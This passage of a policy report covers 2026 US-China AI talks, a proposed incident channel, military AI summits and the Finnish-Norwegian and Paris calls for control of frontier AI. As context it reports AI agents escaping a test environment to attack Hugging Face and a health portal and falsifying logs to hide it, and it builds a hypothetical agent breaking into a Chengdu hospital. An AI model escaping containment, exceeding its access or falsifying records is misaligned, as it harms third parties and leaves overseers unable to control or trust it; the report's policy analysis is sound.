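Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found a "mutually useful ambiguity". Both governments claimed to have achieved stability, but Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. Fudan University (2026) offered a more hopeful view, that the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic talks.

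The officials could draw on a seven-year "Track II" dialogue on AI and national security between Brookings and Tsinghua University, in which former officials and experts test ideas that their governments can later disown. R. David Edelman, a participant, told Hass that both countries worry about terrorists or criminals using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He said the talks were based on mutual interest rather than trust.

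Former American officials also defended the renewed talks, arguing that they would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to withhold information.

In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the first AI dialogue under Trump would take place before Xi's visit to Washington. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York for trade talks, and their teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues", according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which gives no further details about the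 AI discussions.

### Two accounts of the September agreement

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. According to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, Trump wrote before the talks that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. Xi said at the White House that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) summarises China's readout, in which Xi also said that they could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

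Both governments then announced the same two results, a dialogue and an incident channel. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
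| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects" the American wording |
| Link to wider rules | None; dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" | An "important pathway" for global AI, with a central role for the UN |
| Who runs the channel, what triggers it, what each side must share | Not specified | Not specified |

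The disagreement over the name began with Trump, who wrote after the talks that Xi "seemed to like" the new term, "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, saying only that it attached importance to the American position. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the state news agency's bulletin on the agreement, uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. The difference is harmless as long as American officials use the two terms as synonyms. It would matter if "super intelligence" came to mean only systems far beyond today's, because one government's definition would then exclude an ordinary coding agent that broke into a bank.

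The governments differ more seriously about the purpose of the dialogue. The United States wants it to stay bilateral, while China presents it as a step towards global governance of AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported talks but rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Three days after the visit, Guo praised the dialogue as an "important pathway" and repeated that the UN should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

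Neither text explains how the channel would work. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) points out that the White House named no operating mechanism, responsible agencies or types of incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what kind of notification each government would give the other. Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The comparison fits the channel's purpose, which is to prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis, but the channel is useful only if officials know when to use it.

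### One intrusion and the decisions it would require

Suppose an American company is testing an autonomous agent on a practice network. The agent finds a way onto the internet, uses a stolen password to enter the appointment system of a hospital in Chengdu, and copies files that look useful for its task. Nobody told it to do this, and nobody in China has noticed yet.

The American government can warn China about an intrusion only if it knows about it, and the AI company involved may want to investigate for a week before telling anyone, for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would therefore first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. A company's first report may also be wrong. In this summer's attack on the platform Hugging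 Face, for example, OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs.

Once officials in Washington know, they must decide whether the intrusion is serious enough to report. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, in which case they would notify Beijing at once. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Copying a few files would not meet that standard. Before the summit, according to Stan, the United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, which might exclude the hospital attack even if the appointment system failed for a day.

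If every unauthorised login is reported, urgent messages may get lost among the rest, and each message reveals something about a company's work to the other side. In the Chengdu case, an early warning is more useful than a complete one, because a warning sent only after serious harm may arrive when Chinese investigators have already traced the intrusion to an American server and concluded that an American intelligence agency was responsible.

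The officials who receive the warning must then judge whether it is true. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, but the two may look the same from inside the hospital's network. A government could also abuse the channel by describing a failed spying operation as a runaway agent. An assurance that the intrusion was unintended would therefore be worth little without evidence the recipient can check, such as the time of each login, the address it came from and the account the agent used.

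If the agent got in through a software flaw that no one has fixed, sharing that evidence would let the hospital close the flaw but would also show Chinese intelligence how to enter American systems that run the same software. Withholding it would leave the hospital exposed. A workable rule might require the sender to disclose at once which systems the agent entered, whether it has stopped and whom to call, and leave the technical method for a second message. The developer could keep its model and training methods private. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but that whether it lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

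A communication channel needs competent people at both ends. Triolo proposes dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. The American institute, CAISI, is an obvious candidate, but China's choice is less clear because the association it presents as its counterpart is an umbrella group for universities and laboratories. Technical staff could handle the Chengdu case on their own. Sisson argues that communication should reach the two leaders quickly if an incident affects the command of nuclear weapons or similarly critical infrastructure. Officials would have to agree in advance on which systems qualify, because there would be no time to debate this during an emergency.

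A final rule would cover what happens after the warning. China might want the company to delete the copied files and prove it, and the United States might want a promise that China will not retaliate while both sides investigate. Without such terms, a government that reports honestly could be worse off than one that says nothing.

The reverse case is harder in one respect. If an agent built on an open-weight Chinese model broke into an American hospital's network from a rented server in a third country, the Chinese developer would probably not know, so the Chinese government would have nothing to report. The channel therefore works best for models that run only on their developers' servers.

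### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech in New York on 10 November, before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release and for keeping human judgment in command. He said the leaders' meeting would "advance" the new dialogue, which should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". The speech, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), made pre-release testing an explicit subject of the talks, which the September texts had not done.

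Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese readout, summarised in HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control at all times. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* said that China also reported a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, and that the United States had not yet published its own account.

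Bessent made the most specific claim in a television interview the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". That goes well beyond the nuclear promise of 2024, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement released after the talks included such an agreement.

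Bessent also described the agreement in more than one way. He first referred to "any military decisions", which would include a drone's selection of a single target. Moments later he spoke of "major military actions", and then of "no major military operation" starting without human involvement. Under the narrower wording, a commander could approve an offensive and then let machines choose the targets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, supports the idea but warns that without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

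Bessent may have accurately described what the leaders said, and Chinese officials may think their general phrase about human control covers it. But until both governments put the same sentence in writing, the understanding is weaker than the one reached in Lima, which was narrower but appeared in both accounts.

Whether the dialogue has formally met depends on what counts as a meeting. Both September texts refer to the "next" exchange, so the two governments seem to regard the talks in New York as the first. The next was due in November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen within that deadline, but by early December there was no public report of a separate session with its own delegations and agenda. By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced that the Board of Trade, which the two governments set up after the May summit, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that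 a working group on agriculture would follow, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In September the two sides had said they would establish the incident mechanism, but the same article describes it as something they had agreed in principle to explore, with its scope and operation still unclear.

### The military AI summits

Other governments had been trying to write rules for military AI since 2023, when the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. The REAIM summits address military uses, which the Paris Statement and the UN's new panel and dialogue all exclude. The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's short call to action.

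Both countries have since stopped endorsing the summits' texts. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a non-binding Blueprint for Action on risk assessment, human control and measures to build confidence between armed forces. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a set of 20 principles, which affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and call for clear chains of command, testing and training. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine endorsed the principles, but the United States and China did not.

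Nine months later, by Bessent's account, the leaders of both countries accepted one of its central ideas in private. They could do so without endorsing the A Coruña principles, which neither government has done, because an oral understanding between two leaders contains no other commitments, gives other countries no opening to ask about compliance and can be interpreted slightly differently by each government. But armed forces need more detail. An officer who buys a targeting system has to know at what point a person must approve its choice, how long that person has and what information they see. The A Coruña principles at least direct governments to such questions.

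### Chip controls in the same week

On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. The United States already restricted direct sales to China, but a Chinese developer could still rent time on the chips in another country and train a model remotely. The new interim rules are meant to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in data centres abroad.

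Beijing warned the next day that it would take countermeasures if Washington went ahead. One strong option was to resume its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in electronics, to the United States. NDTV noted that China's suspension of the ban was due to expire at the end of the month. Xi did not raise the rules in public in Shenzhen, and the Chinese readout does not address them.

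Trump's policy restricts chip sales to China but allows Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, to be sold there under licence. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while the country builds up its own chip industry. He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

The export controls conflict with the safety talks. American officials want to learn how China tests its models, while the Commerce Department tries to deny Chinese developers the computing power to build better ones. A Chinese official who describes a model's weaknesses might reasonably wonder whether American officials will use that information to write the next export rule. Some cooperation is still possible. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons while each tried to stay ahead,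 and either side can warn the other about a runaway AI agent without giving up an advantage. The rivalry makes the two governments much less likely to exchange test results than alerts, because test results show how good a model is.

### "Globalist regulation" and the G20

In a session that Xi chaired at the APEC summit, Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, 2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that need careful management. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Trump's remarks with Xi's call for human control.

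The two governments' positions differ, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. Xi asked for coordination, but nothing in the reported Chinese readout would limit what a Chinese developer may build. Trump has accepted talks about risk. His government objects to rules written by an international body, and it takes the same position in the G20, a group of large economies that the United States chairs this year.

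In September, the United States asked the other G20 members not to create any new institutions for governing AI. A White House official described the request before a two-day meeting in North Carolina, according to Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick hosted the meeting, and Sam Altman of OpenAI was among the guests. Canada had signalled that it would take the opposite position and wanted safety and public trust to count as well as innovation. The Chinese embassy left open whether its government would take part.

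Stan argues that the request matters even though the G20 cannot compel anyone, because national regulators cite G20 language when they act at home, and a sentence against international oversight would be hard to undo later. That same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, told G20 finance ministers that cyber risk driven by AI was the most immediate threat to financial stability. The warning was awkward for Washington, which did not want the G20 to create a body of this kind for AI.

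Trump and Xi are expected to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of a trade truce that ends on 10 January 2027. It is not known whether the G20 leaders' statement will include the American line on AI institutions, or whether the two governments will use the meeting to settle how the incident channel works. Because trade takes up most of the agenda, a detailed protocol for the channel seems unlikely unless officials have already drafted one.

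### Is this the most that rivalry allows?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the two governments can agree on. In his view, the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each has something to lose by slowing down or revealing much. He still sees value in talks that help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

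Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University sets a similarly low target. He thinks the realistic short-term goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do within its own system to reduce them. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they create enough working institutions that presidents no longer have to step into every dispute. By that standard, the AI track has achieved little so far, since almost everything known about it comes from the leaders' meetings and from Bessent.

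Two governments can also act faster than the 193 members of the United Nations. Edelman doubts that a single world body, such as an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, could keep up with a technology that national governments already struggle to follow. Private companies build most AI, and intergovernmental bodies usually exclude companies. He expects several overlapping levels of governance to develop and does not conclude that bilateral talks are sufficient.

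The argument against relying on the bilateral channel is that it may replace wider rules. The United States can cite its talks with China as proof that it takes the risks seriously while asking the G20 to build nothing. Other countries then depend on talks they cannot observe. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, and a US-China channel would not have helped the Australian officials who had to deal with it.

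There is little evidence so far that the bilateral talks have displaced multilateral coordination. Kratsios rejected global governance of AI at the UN in September 2025, eight months before Trump and Xi agreed to talk, so the talks cannot have caused that refusal. China has kept supporting the UN while negotiating with Washington. Without the talks, the two governments would most likely have had no contact on AI incidents, because the United States had shown no sign of accepting a treaty.

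The risk will grow if the channel starts to work. The two governments would then have to agree on what counts as an incident, and their definition could become the standard simply because their companies build most of the leading models. If they published it, Australia or Kenya could use the same form to report an intrusion, and Costa Rica's UN proposal for compatible incident reports would have a template. If they kept it secret, other governments would have to negotiate their own definition without the two countries whose agents are most likely to appear in the reports.

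## The calls for control of frontier AI in late 2026

The United States and China agreed on their incident channel without involving the other countries whose computers a runaway agent might enter. Some of those countries had begun to draft their own texts. Finland and Norway led a call for control of frontier AI in September 2026. France launched the Paris Call in November, and another appeal came that month from a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. Severe risk had quickly returned to the agenda. Canada and Germany had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which does not contain the word "risk", in February, and seven months later their leaders signed a text about AI systems breaking into real networks.

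### How severe risk came back

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part, according to METR's investigation. Anthropic and Meta also revealed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports. In Australia, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

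Scientists had for years described loss of control as a possibility, and governments could disagree about how likely it was. Intrusions that the developers themselves had admitted were harder to dispute. The victims were also outside the companies. Once an American company's agent has entered another government's health portal, that government can't leave the matter to the company and US regulators.

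People inside the industry then added warnings. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said publicly that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at the company, put the chance of this at more than 10%. Days later Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI called for slower development. Amodei asked for outside evaluators to work inside the companies, for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate.

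Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the newspaper VG that he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, had acted in response to such concerns, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and Norwegian AI researchers disagree about the risks and the speed of development. But a prime minister takes less political risk in asking for tests when the heads of the companies are asking for restraint.

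On 16 September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and inequality. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) also quotes his warning against a "race to the bottom on AI safety". Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. The Council can adopt binding decisions, but the United States and China can each veto them, so it was unlikely to go further than a briefing.

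### The Finnish and Norwegian call

Stubb and Støre launched their initiative at UN headquarters in New York on 21 September, two days before the Council met. The published text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), has 22 signatories. They represent 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission. The Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also gives the number of countries as 20. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission.

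Finland and Norway recruited well beyond their own region. Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Moldova joined from Europe, and Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Bahrain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and South Africa joined from further away. Half of the 20 countries had not signed the Bletchley Declaration. South Africa and Türkiye are missing from the New Delhi list, although endorsing that text would have required much less of them.

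Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at launch. Their absence matters because, of the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments, only Cohere, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are based in a country whose leader signed the call.

The leaders want companies to develop "transparent safety protocols", including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks. They call on governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also call on UN member states to build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that could set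 standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The call for "mandatory" testing is stronger than anything governments had asked of developers at the earlier summits. But it appears in the paragraph addressed to companies, which cannot impose legal duties on themselves. The testing stays voluntary unless each government passes a law, and the leaders did not promise any laws.

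Testing before deployment would also not have prevented the incident that prompted the call, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any customer could use them. A rule that addressed this kind of incident would cover how developers run evaluations, including how they isolate the agents, who monitors them and how quickly someone can stop them. The leaders' request for safety protocols is broad enough to include such a rule, though they didn't specify one.

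Their demand for evaluators' access is better targeted, because the testing network of AI institutes has not yet published a joint test of an unreleased model. Five of the network's ten members, Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU, are represented among the 22 names. If those five made access a shared condition, refusing would do a developer more harm than it does when each institute asks alone.

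The call contains no request for a slowdown. Støre went further in the Finnish announcement, saying that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them. Stubb said countries could compete, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperation was the right choice. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, justified signing on the practical grounds that the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation.

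### A body that convenes states

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Guterres welcomed the idea on the day of the launch. The Emirati state news agency WAM reports that he also welcomed the UN scientific panel's brief on AI safety and the loss of human control, released the same day (*Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026).

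If states set a threshold at a model that can break into a well-defended network without human help, every developer near that level would have to run an agreed test on each new model. An independent party would then have to confirm the result by repeating the test or inspecting the logs. If the model reached the threshold, the institution would call a meeting. The leaders did not say what states could do there. The states might only exchange warnings and patch their systems, which would still be useful, or they might ask the developer's home government to hold the model back.

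No such threshold exists yet, although ministers promised in Seoul to work on one. The Hindustan Times notes that the September call does not specify technical thresholds or create an agency or a compulsory testing regime, so governments would have to negotiate all of these.

The comparison with the IAEA shows how verification can work between states that distrust one another. A state declares its nuclear material, inspectors check the declaration, and the agency's board can report a violation to the Security Council. But inspectors can weigh uranium, and enriching it takes large plants, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights to a few disks. The closest equivalent to an enrichment plant is a data centre big enough to train a frontier model. Such a data centre is hard to hide, but visiting it does not reveal what the model inside can do.

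Membership is the more serious difference. The United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the IAEA from its founding in 1957. An AI agency without the United States and China could write standards and train evaluators, but it would have few frontier models to verify. R. David Edelman's doubt that a single world body could keep up with the technology applies here too, though the proposed institution would have the smaller job of convening states rather than regulating developers, and would not need to write detailed rules for every new model.

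AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, objects to the whole approach. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told the news agency AWP that governments were losing control of the companies that make the technology, not of the technology itself. He said a world agreement would take years to negotiate, and the companies could carry on in the meantime. He argues that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing European legislation and laws against computer intrusion, and by making developers liable. He thinks the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the companies' irresponsible behaviour (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

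He is right about the timing, since the UN needed almost a year of negotiation to set up a scientific panel with no power over anyone. His remedy is less simple than he suggests. Hacking laws generally punish deliberate break-ins, so a prosecutor would have to show what an executive knew about agents that acted without instructions. Civil liability fits such cases better. Most signatories of the call could not use American law, so they need another way to influence companies in California. They can enforce their existing laws while they negotiate.

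### Paris, 9 November: who attended and who signed

France, which had not signed in September, convened its own meeting seven weeks later. On the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 people, some at the Élysée Palace and others by video. According to the French presidency's statement, reported in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the meeting followed up on talks between political leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Evian.

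*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) names six countries that signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone also took part, as did US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, but their countries are not among the six.

| Country | September call, at launch | Took part in Paris on 9 November | Signed the Paris Call, at launch |
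|---|---|---|---|
| France | No | Yes, as host | Yes |
| Canada, Finland, Norway, Netherlands, Bahrain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone | No | Yes | No |
| United States | No | Yes, the Treasury secretary | No |
| The other 15 countries of the September call | Yes | Not among the leaders listed | No |
| China | No | Not among the leaders listed | No |

Five of the six governments that signed the Paris Call in its first days had already signed the September text, so the Call had added only France to the governments asking for stronger control. Germany, Singapore, Kenya and a dozen other signatories of the September text had not signed the Call. Macron nevertheless wrote that "we secured commitments from everyone" on three priorities, as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). His claim may reflect the mood of the discussion,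 but it doesn't match the list of signatories.

The text remains open for signature, so the number of signatories may have grown. By late November, a figure of 18 heads of state and government was circulating. This matches neither the six founding signatories nor the nine countries, including France, whose leaders the Élysée listed as participants. Without names, it is unclear which governments have accepted the commitments and which only took part in a discussion.

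Its company signatories distinguish the Paris Call from the September text. Ten companies signed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google and Meta did not sign, and none of the ten is Chinese. Sakana AI, based in Tokyo, and Synthesia, based in London, signed although the Japanese and British governments had not.

### What the signatories promised

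The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the work it builds on, including the Seoul commitments, the September call and the Security Council meeting. It reports agreement on the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework", quick results on transparency and incident reporting, and rigorous evaluation standards. The signatories make commitments in three areas.

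First, governments, researchers and developers promise a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, using the testing network's work. Evaluators are to focus on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and on loss of control, all of which the 2025 Paris Statement left out. Signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository.

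Such a repository could prevent confusion like that over the three maths scores in the network's pilot. If every entry gave the model version, the prompt, the limits and the scoring rule, a ministry in Oslo could see why its result differed from one in Ottawa. Its usefulness would depend largely on who decides what counts as sensitive. Instructions for making a pathogen clearly do, but a developer might claim that an embarrassing failure rate does too. The repository could at least record that a test for weapons knowledge took place, who ran it and whether the model passed, without publishing the questions.

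The signatories promise better early warning and notification of incidents, including cyberattacks and possible losses of control, and they will study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation on them. Governments also plan secure and confidential channels through which whistleblowers can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. An engineer could then warn an authority about a dangerous test without having to resign and go to the press. Protection from retaliation depends on the law where the engineer works, however, so a French official could keep a Californian's name secret but could not stop her American employer from dismissing her.

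The third set of promises concerns responsibility. Developers of advanced models promise to publish their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks, help qualified independent experts evaluate the systems, set up ways to interrupt them, and strengthen internal oversight. Policymakers promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

An off switch is only useful if whoever controls it knows when to use it. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably behind it. It could have stopped them at any point in that week. The promise therefore needs to include monitoring and a rule about what must trigger a shutdown. It is also hard to apply to open-weight models like those that Mistral publishes and Hugging Face hosts.

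Liability raises questions that no single government can answer. For example, a Dutch logistics firm might rent an agent from an American developer, run it on servers in Finland and give it a routine task, and the agent might then shut down a hospital in Norway. The hospital could sue the firm, which chose the agent, or the developer, which trained it. The firm would say that its instructions were harmless, and the developer would say that its contract forbade the use. If a Norwegian court ordered the developer to pay, the hospital might still need an American court to enforce the judgment. The governments in Paris agreed to clarify such cases, both to protect victims and to give companies legal certainty, but these aims can conflict. A low cap on damages makes the developer's costs predictable but leaves the hospital to cover any losses above the cap.

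CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc points to the absence of shared risk limits. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's statement also contains no timetable or sanctions. The Call is weaker on limits than the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to set thresholds. The French presidency described the Call as the first declaration to bring together companies' commitments to an international response, but that is true only in a narrow sense, since 16 companies had already made joint commitments in Seoul. The Call is new in that governments and developers signed one document and gave each other tasks.

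### The British and Japanese positions

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, joined by video. According to Libnanews, he offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and said he would put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. His government wants international standards, and it presented cooperation on risk alongside AI's possible benefits in treating cancer and dementia. Britain did not sign the Paris Call, and none of this explains why. The Call deals directly with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, so it answers the complaint Britain made about the 2025 statement.

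Three days later Britain signed a separate text with Norway, one of the founding signatories. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers computing power, defence, AI security and international governance. Britain is evidently willing to work on AI with the same partners. The G20 would be a larger forum that includes both the United States and China, but the United States has asked the group not to create any new AI institutions. Britain would have to persuade it to change its position.

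Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges between countries on risk assessment and mentioned the expertise of Japan's AI institute. She also stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. These positions are consistent if Japan wants common tests but national rules, since two countries can use the same test for cyberattack skills and then decide differently whether a model with a given score may go on sale. They are harder to reconcile with the common framework for managing risk that the Paris signatories promised, because managing risk includes deciding which models may go on sale.

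### The Bridgetown summit

The call from Bridgetown, also in November, was to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing the risks of AI. This is a more definite request than September's, because a government can explore an institution by commissioning a paper, but to begin talks it has to appoint negotiators and tell them what they may accept.

Barbados, the host, is in a different position from Finland and France. It is not on the launch list of either earlier text, has no frontier developer to regulate, and has too small a market to put pressure on one. A small state like this can gain more from a multilateral negotiation, where it has a seat, than from an agreement among the countries that already have AI institutes. But including more countries would slow the talks, which would also add another forum alongside the UN Dialogue, the summit series and the testing network. The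 September signatories asked states to build on existing mechanisms, and the Bridgetown appeal would do the most good if negotiators did this by working within one of them.

### Can middle powers bind companies based elsewhere?

Middle powers are states other than the United States and China with enough weight to shape international rules. The September call and the Paris Call both came from such states, and both concern models built mostly by other countries' companies. The states can influence those companies mainly by persuading them to sign or by setting conditions for selling to their own citizens.

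A company's commitment takes effect across borders as soon as it signs, whereas a treaty takes longer. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted the Paris Call although the American government did not. If the two companies keep their promise to let foreign experts evaluate their models, Norway will have outside evaluations that it could not obtain from the American government.

Such promises have a poor record, however. Mistral, which broke its Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, has now signed the Paris Call. Anthropic and OpenAI have also signed, but their restraint now depends partly on what competitors do, and two of the most important, Google and Meta, have not signed. Anthropic's signature will mean more if Britain's institute can test the company's next model before release, which it reportedly could not do with Mythos 5.1. The US government could also prevent an American company from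 keeping the promise by forbidding it to show a model to foreigners, as it did in June.

Macron has proposed the firmer method of making market access conditional on the Call's principles. Before selling a model, a developer would have to show that independent experts had tested it, that the company reported serious incidents and that it could shut the model down. Companies that wanted access to the market would have a reason to comply even if they disagreed with the principles or their home governments disagreed with France.

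There is some evidence that this works, since the largest American developers expanded their safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. A large market's rules can also shape products sold elsewhere, because running separate test procedures for each country is expensive.

The six founding signatories of the Paris Call do not share a single market. France, Finland and the Netherlands belong to the EU's single market, where they cannot simply shut out a product on their own, and Norway follows most of its rules. A condition with real weight would have to come from the EU, which is not among the founding signatories, although von der Leyen signed the September call. Canada and Bahrain would need their own laws.

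Europe's protests in June, when Washington cut off access to Anthropic's models, also weaken the threat. A government that has called a model critical infrastructure will find it hard to ban it over a missing test report, and the developer knows this. Denying access would hurt European companies first, while their competitors in other countries kept using the model.

Washington would probably resist too, as Vance's speech in Paris suggests. It could respond to a French condition with tariffs or new limits on exports of chips and models. Governments could reduce that risk by applying the same test to Mistral as to OpenAI and accepting results from CAISI, the American institute, where its methods met the common standard. These steps would make the condition look less like protection for European industry.

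The hardest problem is that market rules apply only when a company sells something. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before they were a product, and a developer can use a dangerous model for its own research without ever offering it to customers in Europe. A regulator could address this by making sales depend on how the company tests and supervises all its models, including unreleased ones, much as a food authority inspects foreign factories as well as finished goods. Foreign evaluators would then need access to American laboratories. Even this would have limits for open-weight models, because a user in France can download weights from the internet even if no company is allowed to sell the model there.

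Some middle powers have stronger leverage than a ban on sales. The Netherlands, which signed both texts, is home to ASML, whose machines are essential for making the most advanced chips. Neither text contains a threat to withhold these machines, and withholding them would damage the Dutch economy and the country's alliance with Washington. A narrower demand seems more realistic, namely that developers let evaluators from several countries test a model before selling it to those countries' governments. Health services, armies and tax offices are large customers, and governments can decide what to buy without a treaty.

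## Why states sign, refuse or stay away

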